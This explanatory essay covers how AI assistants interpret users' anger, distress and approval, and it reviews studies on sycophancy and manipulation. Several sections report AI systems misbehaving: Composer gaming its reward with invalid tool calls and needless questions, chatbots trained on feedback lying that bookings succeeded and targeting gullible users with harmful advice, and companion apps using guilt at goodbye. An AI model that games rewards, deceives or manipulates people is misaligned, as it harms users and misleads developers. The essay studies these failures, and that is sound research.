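In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On a Friday, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday, the company saw that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

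OpenAI's update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's chatbots showed a similar trade-off, becoming less helpful as Meta gave more weight to heart reactions.

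This was an early assessment. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not report a test that varied only the thumbs feedback. Meta changed one weight at a time, so its experiment is better evidence that training on approval can make a model less helpful.

OpenAI's account better explains how a company can miss the problem. The model's results looked good in standard tests and in a small user trial, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how people used the product. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings and then checks it with the same kind of ratings, neither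 step will reveal a mistake about what the ratings mean.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before this account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would probably catch some flattery that people tire of. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict.

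### What complaints teach

A written complaint can carry more information than a heart or thumb reaction. For example, a developer who reads "You changed my headings" knows what to fix. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information makes a better training signal.

To find the complaints, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read whole conversations and mark the messages that contained feedback. It found only 36 percent of the messages that human labellers had marked, and 39 percent of the messages it marked contained no feedback. Current models would probably do better. The human labellers sometimes disagreed with each other, especially about the type of complaint.

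The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace ones that users had complained about. They gave it either the original request alone, or the request, the old answer and the complaint. For comparison, they also had it rewrite randomly chosen answers. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. The table gives the results for conversations from the WildChat collection. MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench consists of longer, more detailed requests from real users.

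| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Disliked answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Disliked answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. With conversations from a second collection, including it helped Vicuna but not Mistral on the short questions. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a better model, since Mistral improved greatly even with random answers.

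Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. For example, if a user complains that an answer is too short, a model trained on a longer version may start giving long answers to people who asked for short ones, because training applied good evidence about one user's wishes to everyone.

Training only on whether users had praised or criticised an answer did no better, and on WildBench it left Vicuna worse than before. Liu and colleagues assume each complaint refers to the latest answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. They did not test whether a model learns more from angry complaints than from mild ones.

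Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers in each group, whether praised, criticised or neither, so they were not a major cause of complaints. The bias against refusals in Meta's data may therefore arise more because people don't praise refusals than because they object to them.

### Coding tools

Coding tools may be a good place to learn from complaints, because the tool's developer can also see what happens to the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its AI model Composer on users' responses. Cursor collects responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. It can release a new version every five hours.

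In a trial with users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the measure of whether Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent. Response times also fell by 10 percent, so some users may have complained less because they waited less. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor identifies dissatisfied messages, or whether it considers how angry they are. Anthropic's Claude Code does check for swearing, but according to the developer who analysed its leaked code, it uses the results only to record how users feel.

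Cursor's model, Composer, learned two ways to avoid low rewards. One was to make invalid requests to tools, such as the one that reads files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid requests, so these failures didn't count. It fixed this by treating such requests as bad examples.

Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits began to fall, and Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Asking first is often right. The user who wanted one date corrected would probably have welcomed a question before the assistant changed her headings. But a model that asks because questions carry no penalty will also ask about changes she has clearly requested, such as the date correction.

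Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat, because people who are trying to get something done notice when it doesn't help. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, because a programmer will often find out that an edit doesn't work, while a user who gets a cheerful goodbye may never find out what a better reply would have been.

They expect future models to work for hours at a time, so users will respond less often but judge a finished result. They think this will make the feedback clearer, but it may also make the feedback harder to trace to a particular change. If a programmer returns after three hours to find 60 changed files and writes "what is this mess?", her anger could be about any of them.

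### Signals from people who say nothing

Developers can also learn from users who don't react openly. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, had 59 paid workers ask chatbots about topics of their own choice. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the mouse's position and, through a webcam, where each worker was looking. In about half of the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

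Reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 percent, mostly because people tended to read more of an answer they liked and spend longer on it. The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, partly because workers had to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll.

The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the examples on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 percent.

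Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. When the predictions used mouse data but no gaze data, an AI judge's ratings of the models' answers rose by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. Training on the preferences that workers had stated raised them by only 0.11. This is odd, because the predictions did not always match those preferences. The researchers think it helped that each prediction came with a confidence level, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases.

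These signals measure attention, and people attend to things they don't like, too. A user might read an answer three times because it confuses her. Reading habits also varied widely, with some workers reading steadily to the end, others repeatedly going back, and some barely reading the answers at all. A worker who never reads to the end may still be happy with the answers.

Facial expressions and mouse movements provide plenty of data about each person, but their causes are often unclear. A complaint about a heading is much clearer, but many users never write one. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

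Hearts are even rarer. At Meta's average rate, a user who receives 20 replies a day would send one about every 50 days, far too seldom for an assistant to learn her tastes. A developer has to pool hearts from many users, and the model learns what pleases the people who send them. Suppose one user in ten sends hearts and likes warm replies, while the other nine prefer short, plain ones and never react. Making the chatbot warmer would increase the number of hearts, and the data would not show that most users liked it less. If some of them left, the company might notice, but it would not know why.

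## Changing a person's emotion instead of learning from it

A chatbot trained to get hearts from users can get more of them by doing what users need or by putting users in the mood to send hearts, regardless of what they need, and training rewards both equally.

### A smile as reward and a smile as evidence

Suppose an assistant notices a bug in a user's software and has time either to fix it or to flatter her about her project. Fixing the bug is worth 10 units to her and pleases her with probability 0.6, since she may not notice the repair. Flattery is worth 2 units and pleases her with probability 0.9.

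A reward agent gets one point whenever the user is pleased. It expects 0.9 points from flattering her and 0.6 from the repair, so it flatters her, and she gets 2 units instead of 10. Knowing her better wouldn't make the agent more helpful, because it would use the knowledge to write more pleasing compliments.

An evidence agent tries to satisfy the user's preferences, which it assumes are fixed but doesn't fully know. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that she wants the bug fixed. The repair is worth 12.5 units if she does and nothing if she has come to rely on the odd behaviour, which gives the average of 10. The agent therefore fixes the bug and uses her reaction to update its confidence. If the repair pleases her 70 percent of the time when she wanted it and 20 percent when she didn't, a pleased reaction raises the agent's confidence from 80 percent to 93 percent, and a displeased one lowers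 it to 60 percent. It would choose flattery over fixing bugs of this kind only after four displeased reactions in a row.

Flattery pleases her 90 percent of the time whether or not she wants the bug fixed. A smile at a compliment therefore leaves the agent's estimate at 80 percent, so the agent has no reason to seek that smile. It even has a small reason not to flatter her while it repairs the bug, because a smile at the compliment could hide her reaction to the repair.

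All this depends on the agent knowing that flattery pleases almost anyone. Suppose its designers instead believe that people enjoy praise mainly when they badly need encouragement. They assume that praise is worth 20 units to the one user in ten who needs it and nothing to the others, so its average value is still 2. They also assume that praise has a 90 percent chance of pleasing a user who needs it and a 30 percent chance of pleasing one who doesn't.

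The agent praises the user in a few conversations when there is nothing to fix. Each smile triples the agent's estimate of the odds that she needs encouragement, which start at 1:9 and reach 3:1 after three smiles. The agent now values praise at 15 units, and the next time it finds a bug, it compliments her. An occasional frown won't correct the estimate. A frown divides the odds by seven, but she smiles nine times for every frown, and nine smiles multiply the odds by nearly 20,000.

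The chatbots that Meta trained on heart reactions and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew were close to reward agents, since their training rewarded users' reactions. But one could also describe a reward model as an evidence agent with a bad model of flattery, because it treats a heart as a sign of a good answer regardless of what prompted it.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In most tasks, another copy of it played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and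 repeated the process with the new version. About 128,000 opening prompts covered therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was doing harm. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell and wanted someone to tell her it was okay. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her how to avoid detection. In the booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

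Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so in a further experiment with the therapy-like conversations, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Notes available to the chatbot described these users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly.

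Such a small group can matter if a chatbot treats its members differently from other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouraging a harmful habit raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. A chatbot that encouraged the habit in everyone would lose an average of 2.88 points per conversation. One that encouraged it only in the gameable 2 percent would gain an average of 0.06 points, with no lower ratings from other users to offset the gain.

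The chatbot learned to target gameable users without a note saying who was gullible. In one version, these users differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others. To learn a person's values from her emotions, an assistant needs to be able to work out what she responds to, but here that ability made the chatbot more dangerous.

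Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tasks. In the booking tasks, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training.

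No real people took part. The researchers designed the gameable users to reward harm, so the study shows what training can do when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The models were also small by current standards, although harmful behaviour emerged in every size the researchers tried from a second model family.

### What companion apps say at goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied companion apps that people use. Such apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most earn more when users stay longer. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

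On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used an emotional appeal or similar pressure to keep the user on the app. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics.

The audit doesn't show where the appeals came from. A company may have asked for them, or training on engagement may have produced them. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters, which may be clingy because somebody wrote them that way.

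In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, then said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five appeals based on the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using such an app. The ordinary farewell was slightly plainer in this study.

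| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Inclination to quit (other participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| She has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| She complains that she got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| She says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| She says she exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

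Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five appeals. Enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75 percent of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" A system that measured success by the number of messages would still count these conversations as successful.

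The promise of one more thing kept people longest. Readers found it more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it did not make them more inclined to quit. A company that judged by users' anger whether it had gone too far would therefore keep using this appeal. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the appeal worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

These participants had no particular reason to leave when they did, since the goodbye was part of the study. Someone who needs to catch a train might ignore Jessie. The average delay was under two minutes. The study also can't show how such appeals affect someone who hears them every night.

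### When an assistant can change what a person wants

Most of the people who kept writing to Jessie still wanted to leave. An assistant can also change what people want, and even an evidence agent handles this badly, because it assumes that preferences are fixed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits, so it does that. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Her smile is accurate evidence of what she now wants, but she wants it because of the assistant's influence.

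In their model, θₜ is the person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. She evaluates everything from her current state, and the assistant's actions affect which state she will be in next. A system that adds up her satisfaction at each moment maximises the expected value of

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where R is how she evaluates a step from state of mind θₜ, s is the situation and a is the assistant's action. The sum includes no penalty for changing θ, so it can pay to make her easier to please.

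In another of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would rate each later one at +100. His total rating reaches +100 after three steps and keeps rising, so the best policy by that measure is to convert him.

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. But it would also use clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily, as OpenAI promised to do, would discourage clickbait. But it could make matters worse for someone like Alice, who never tires of being soothed.

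Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. The table applies four of them to Alice.

| Whose view counts | What the assistant would do | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | Soothe her | It pays to make her easy to please |
| Alice's at the end | Soothe her, even if she hates it at first | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
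| Alice's at the start | Refuse her fast food for good | She can't change her mind for good reasons |
| That of every Alice she could become | Only what all of them find at least as good as no help | There may be very little it can do |

The last of these is a requirement that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(do nothing; θ) for every state θ the person could reach, where EU is the expected total of her evaluations from that state. Fixing a bug would pass if the user wants it fixed whether she is angry or calm. Soothing her until she stops asking about it would fail, because while she is angry, she would rather have no reply. The test is less useful for Alice, since one possible Alice wants to hear about vegetables and another doesn't.

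Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows exactly what each possible Alice wants, so reading her emotions better would not settle which Alice it should serve.

### Calming a person and removing her complaint

Sometimes it is right to change how a person feels. A caller in a smoke-filled flat may be too frightened to give her address. Calming her helps her say it, and she wants to get out whether she is frightened or calm. Similarly, a user may be so furious that she types only insults. If a patient reply calms her enough to say which file is missing, her complaint becomes clearer even though she is less angry.

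Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the assistant apologises so warmly that she gives up on it. She is calmer, but she hasn't got her money, and the company has lost a sign that something is wrong. Users also try to influence assistants, for instance by showing anger for effect, but a company can test thousands of apologies and keep the one that ends the most complaints.

One could separate these cases by asking whether the person consented, whether the assistant addressed the cause of her emotion, and whether she would object if it told her what it was doing.

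| Case | Did she consent? | Does it address the cause? | Would she object if told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming the caller so that she can give her address | There was no time to ask | Yes | No |
| Apologising until the customer drops her refund | No | No | Yes |
| Comforting a widow who wants company | Yes | Nothing could | No |
| Praising the pharmacist's plan to steal | She asked for it | No | Probably not |
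| Promising one more thing at goodbye | Perhaps in the app's terms | There is no complaint to address | Some people would |

Consent is a poor test because it can't be applied to the caller and would permit encouraging the pharmacist. People can also consent without knowing what they have agreed to, or because an earlier conversation changed their minds, as with Alice.

Asking about the cause rules out the refund case and the pharmacist's, but it also seems to count against comforting the widow. The question works better if it applies only to causes somebody could do something about. Even then, someone has to decide what the cause is. The pharmacist might say her problem is a lack of money, which the chatbot's advice does address.

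The question about objecting is practical because an assistant can often answer it by saying what it is doing. If the assistant says "I'm going to count breaths with you so that you can tell me the address", the counting still works, but an apology doesn't work if the assistant adds that it is meant to make the person forget about the refund. The answer also depends on when the assistant asks, since Alice would have objected at the start but not at the end. Asking beforehand protects her, but it would also rule out some therapy that people resist at first and are later glad of.

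Together, the questions about causes and objections sort most of these cases correctly, as long as the person answers before anyone has tried to influence her. The goodbye case remains difficult because people can recognise the promise of one more thing as manipulative and still not want to leave the app.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans harmful exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that the European Commission's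 non-binding guidelines include the example of designs that manipulate users into large financial commitments. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Keeping someone in a chat for another minute and a half would probably not count as significant harm, but doing it every night to a lonely teenager might.

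A separate ban covers inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were concerned about the power employers and schools have over people and about the technology's unreliability. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The guidelines exclude written text but, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, include keystrokes, so the ban stops an employer from inferring an employee's anger from how she types but not from what she writes.

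CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the guidelines' examples include a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't protect the people who call in, but other laws may. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU privacy law by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices.

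Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings extra duties for the companies that make and use it. Companies that use it must also tell people about it by the time the system first analyses them, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains. However, the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, so these rules can cover a voice assistant that infers anger from a user's tone, but not a chatbot that infers it from typed words.

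The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the bans on manipulation and emotion inference unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

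There is a privacy argument for stricter rules on faces and voices than on text. Prégent notes that sensors can detect signs other people can't see, such as a heartbeat or a slight change in the skin. People have little control over these signs, but they can usually reread a message before sending it.

But a person may tell a chatbot things that her face would never reveal in a meeting. An assistant also doesn't need biometric data to manipulate her. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained used only text, and so did Jessie.

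## How an assistant should answer an angry, distressed or enthusiastic message

An assistant usually has to answer an emotional message before it can know whether the emotion reflects a lasting value, but many good replies are the same either way.

### Three messages

The angry message here is the one about the reformatted project plan. The distressed message comes from a user whose assistant has booked her flights and hotel. At eleven at night she writes, "I can't do this. Cancel my whole trip." The enthusiastic message comes from an office manager who asked for a party invitation and got a funny one. She writes, "I LOVE this!!! Write all my emails like this from now on."

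| Step | Angry | Distressed | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emotion about? | The unrequested edits | The trip, or news from somewhere else | The invitation |
| What else would explain it? | She minds such edits only in finished documents, or she is in a hurry | She wants to go but can't face the planning, or someone at home is ill | She likes how short it is, or she is looking forward to the party |
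| What to change now | Restore the layout and keep the new date | Nothing irreversible | Nothing, since the invitation is fine |
| What to ask | Nothing yet | Whether to cancel everything or only part of it | Whether "all" includes difficult emails, when one comes up |
| What to remember | She objected to layout changes in this file | What she decides | She asked for this style after a party invitation |

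The assistant doesn't need to ask the angry user anything straight away, because the repair is the same whatever caused the anger. Cancelling the trip would be right if the distressed user no longer wants to go, but a serious mistake if she only needs someone else to plan the airport transfer, so the assistant should ask her first.

The enthusiastic user has given a standing instruction, which is better evidence about what she wants in future emails than an outburst would be. But she hasn't made clear which emails it covers. If her next email invites a colleague to lunch, the assistant can just make it funny, but if it tells a customer that the company has lost his order, the assistant should ask whether she wants humor. It should ask only when the possible explanations of her message would lead it to write different emails, because otherwise the question would interrupt her without changing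 the result.

### Acting at once or asking first

Suppose asking the distressed user a question causes her 1 unit of trouble, and cancelling a trip she still wants causes her 10. Let p be the probability that her wish to cancel will last. Cancelling at once does harm only if she would have changed her mind, so the expected trouble is 10(1 − p). Asking causes 1 unit whether or not her wish lasts. The assistant should therefore cancel at once only if 10(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.9.

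If the loss from a mistake is only 2, perhaps because she could rebook at the same price, the threshold falls to 0.5. In general, if the loss from asking is a and the loss from a mistake is m, the threshold is 1 − a/m.

Waiting for an answer can also cause a loss. Suppose the hotel charges a fee worth 3 units after midnight and she may not answer before then. She loses the 3 units only if she wants to cancel, so the expected loss from asking is now 1 + 3p, and the threshold drops to 9/13, or about 0.69. An assistant that estimated p at 0.7 would have asked her without the fee, but should now cancel. It may also avoid the choice by cancelling only what it can rebook for free.

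The calculation assumes that her answer settles the matter, but she will answer in the same state in which she wrote. Suppose p starts at 0.7, and she would confirm a lasting wish 95 percent of the time and a passing one 60 percent of the time. A "yes" then raises p only to 0.79. If the assistant asks an hour later, when she would confirm a passing wish only 20 percent of the time, a "yes" raises p to 0.92.

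If the assistant followed the formula literally, it would respond to an immediate "yes" by asking again. I think that would be wrong, because the trip is hers and she has confirmed what she wants. The formula leaves out the value of her deciding for herself. An assistant can use the threshold to decide whether to ask, but once she has understood the question, her answer should determine whether it cancels.

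The wording of the question therefore matters. The assistant could say, "The hotel refunds everything until Friday, but the flights are non-refundable. Shall I cancel both, or just the hotel for now?" This gives her facts she may not have had, and she could answer without discussing her feelings. Asking "Are you sure? You seem upset" would give her only her own mood to think about.

### Tone, action and memory

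An assistant can respond to emotion by changing its tone, its actions or what it stores about the user. Each change usually requires more evidence than the one before, because mistakes become more harmful.

If an assistant writes more gently to someone who wasn't upset, she may find it slightly odd. Suppose we count that as a loss of 0.5, and asking whether she would like a gentler tone as a loss of 1. Asking is then worse than making this mistake, so the assistant should go by its best guess.

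Actions differ in how much harm they do if they turn out to be wrong. Restoring the layout of the project plan would do little harm, while cancelling flights can cost a lot of money.

A stored belief affects later conversations. Suppose the assistant wrongly records that the distressed user no longer likes travel, and its suggestions are worse by 2 units in each of 20 later conversations. The total loss is 40 units, which puts the threshold for storing the belief at 0.975. In the worked example about the project plan, the probability that the user cares about being asked was 0.48 after her outburst and 0.59 after her next reaction. Either is high enough to justify leaving her headings alone next time, but far too low to justify a permanent rule. Storing a belief is rarely urgent, so the assistant can ask, "Should I leave the layout alone in all your documents?"

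An assistant that keeps notes about a user can record what happened and leave the interpretation for later. "She objected when I changed the layout of a client's plan" is a better note than "She hates formatting changes" because it stays true even if she was only in a hurry, and the assistant can combine it with whatever she does next. A note such as "gets angry easily" is worse still, since it would bias how the assistant reads every later complaint, including justified ones. The assistant can check a note by considering whether the user could read it without feeling insulted.

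### Who caused the trouble, and what fixes it

An assistant facing an angry user needs a starting estimate of whether it is to blame. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large-scale figures, drawn from 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai over two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model labelled each conversation, and the Stanford researchers saw only totals for groups of conversations.

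One study defines friction as anything that slows a user's progress, from a vague request to an invented fact, and found it in 49.7 percent of conversations. The model alone caused 38.6 percent of these cases, mostly because it couldn't do what the user needed. The user alone caused 19.4 percent, nearly always by leaving something out. In the other 42.0 percent, the user left something out and the model then misunderstood, so each made the other's mistake worse.

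The model therefore contributed to about four cases in five. But an assistant that always accepted all the blame would be right in fewer than two cases in five, and users wouldn't learn from its apologies what to do differently. These are only starting estimates, because most friction probably doesn't make anyone angry, and the mix of causes may be different when it does. The angry user's request to fix one date, for instance, was clear. The study also excludes Anthropic's coding tools, where an assistant can do much more damage to someone's files.

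Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7 percent of conversations with friction. The researchers call an outcome productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning.

| What the user did | Share of productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked whether there was a misunderstanding (all methods) | 67.1% |
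| Repaired the misunderstanding directly (all methods) | 61.8% |

Rewording a request without changing it was less successful, and led to confusion, delay or failure in 19.8 percent of cases.

The study doesn't show that challenging the model's reasoning causes better outcomes, because someone who can say where the reasoning went wrong already understands the problem fairly well. The researchers also checked each type of label on only ten conversations. The labeling model at first agreed with them 56 percent of the time, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on all ten. That doesn't show how accurate it was on the other quarter of a million conversations.

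The useful repairs all say what is wrong, but angry messages often don't. Shao and colleagues class vague dissatisfaction as a passive response because it leaves the assistant to find the fix. "Why do you always wreck everything?" would probably count as vague dissatisfaction. The assistant knows what it changed in the file, though, so it can supply the missing detail: "I also renumbered the headings, added bullet points and changed the font. I've undone all three and kept the new date." If the user was angry about something else, such as a paragraph she thinks is missing, she can then say so.

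Researchers have found that some users respond to refusals with urgency, emotional stakes or social pressure. An assistant should reconsider a refusal if the user's reply contains a relevant new fact, but even real distress doesn't by itself make a harmful request acceptable.

### What warmth does to accuracy

Training a language model to use a warmer tone can make its answers worse, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the new replies. They then asked the original and warmer models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

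The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes, and the gap changed when the prompt included a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
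| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they have been feeling down about everything and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

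Warm models gave worse answers than the originals, and the gap was not significantly wider when users expressed anger or happiness.

The training process itself doesn't seem to cause the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on curt, neutral versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

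Many companies set an assistant's tone with written instructions instead of training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this approach on two models in an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training, but error rates still rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

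These models are now old, and the experiments don't show that current assistants have the same fault. The added feelings were also irrelevant to the questions, whereas the distressed traveller's feelings are part of what she is asking about. Perhaps more importantly, the warmth the researchers trained for included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people may well learn to agree with them. Sympathy without validation might do much less harm, but the study didn't test the two separately.

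An assistant could reduce the risk by first working out what it would tell a calm user and then choosing how to say it. It can be gentle with the distressed traveller, but it should still tell her that her flights are non-refundable.

### Anger at somebody else

Many angry messages are about a partner, a boss or a flatmate, and the easiest way to please the user is to take her side. Myra Cheng and her colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

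The researchers also tested how flattering answers affect people. As Fortune (2026) describes the published study, 1,605 participants imagined that they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the post's author to be in the wrong, while AI had sided with the author. Participants read either the AI's flattering answer or one based on the human verdict. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model, then wrote a letter to the other person. Those who got flattering answers were less willing to apologise, admit fault or repair the relationship.

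Participants still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. A company that trained on their ratings would get a more flattering model, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

The Oxford models' warmth made them agreeable, but a colder tone would not have solved this, because a model can also be agreeable in neutral language. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often used neutral, academic language instead. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

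The study didn't compare angry users with calm ones, so it doesn't show whether anger makes models more flattering, but it does suggest what to avoid. If a user writes that her flatmate is a selfish pig who never washes up, the assistant can accept that she is furious and that the dishes are dirty without agreeing with the insult, because it has heard only her side. It might ask what the flatmate would say about the dishes, or offer to help her write a message she wouldn't regret the next day.

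### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude and acknowledges that the model may not always live up to them.

The constitution tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, and someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about the others, though Claude doesn't have to fix them. The assistant with the project plan could have followed this advice, and avoided the argument, by correcting the date and mentioning that the headings were inconsistent.

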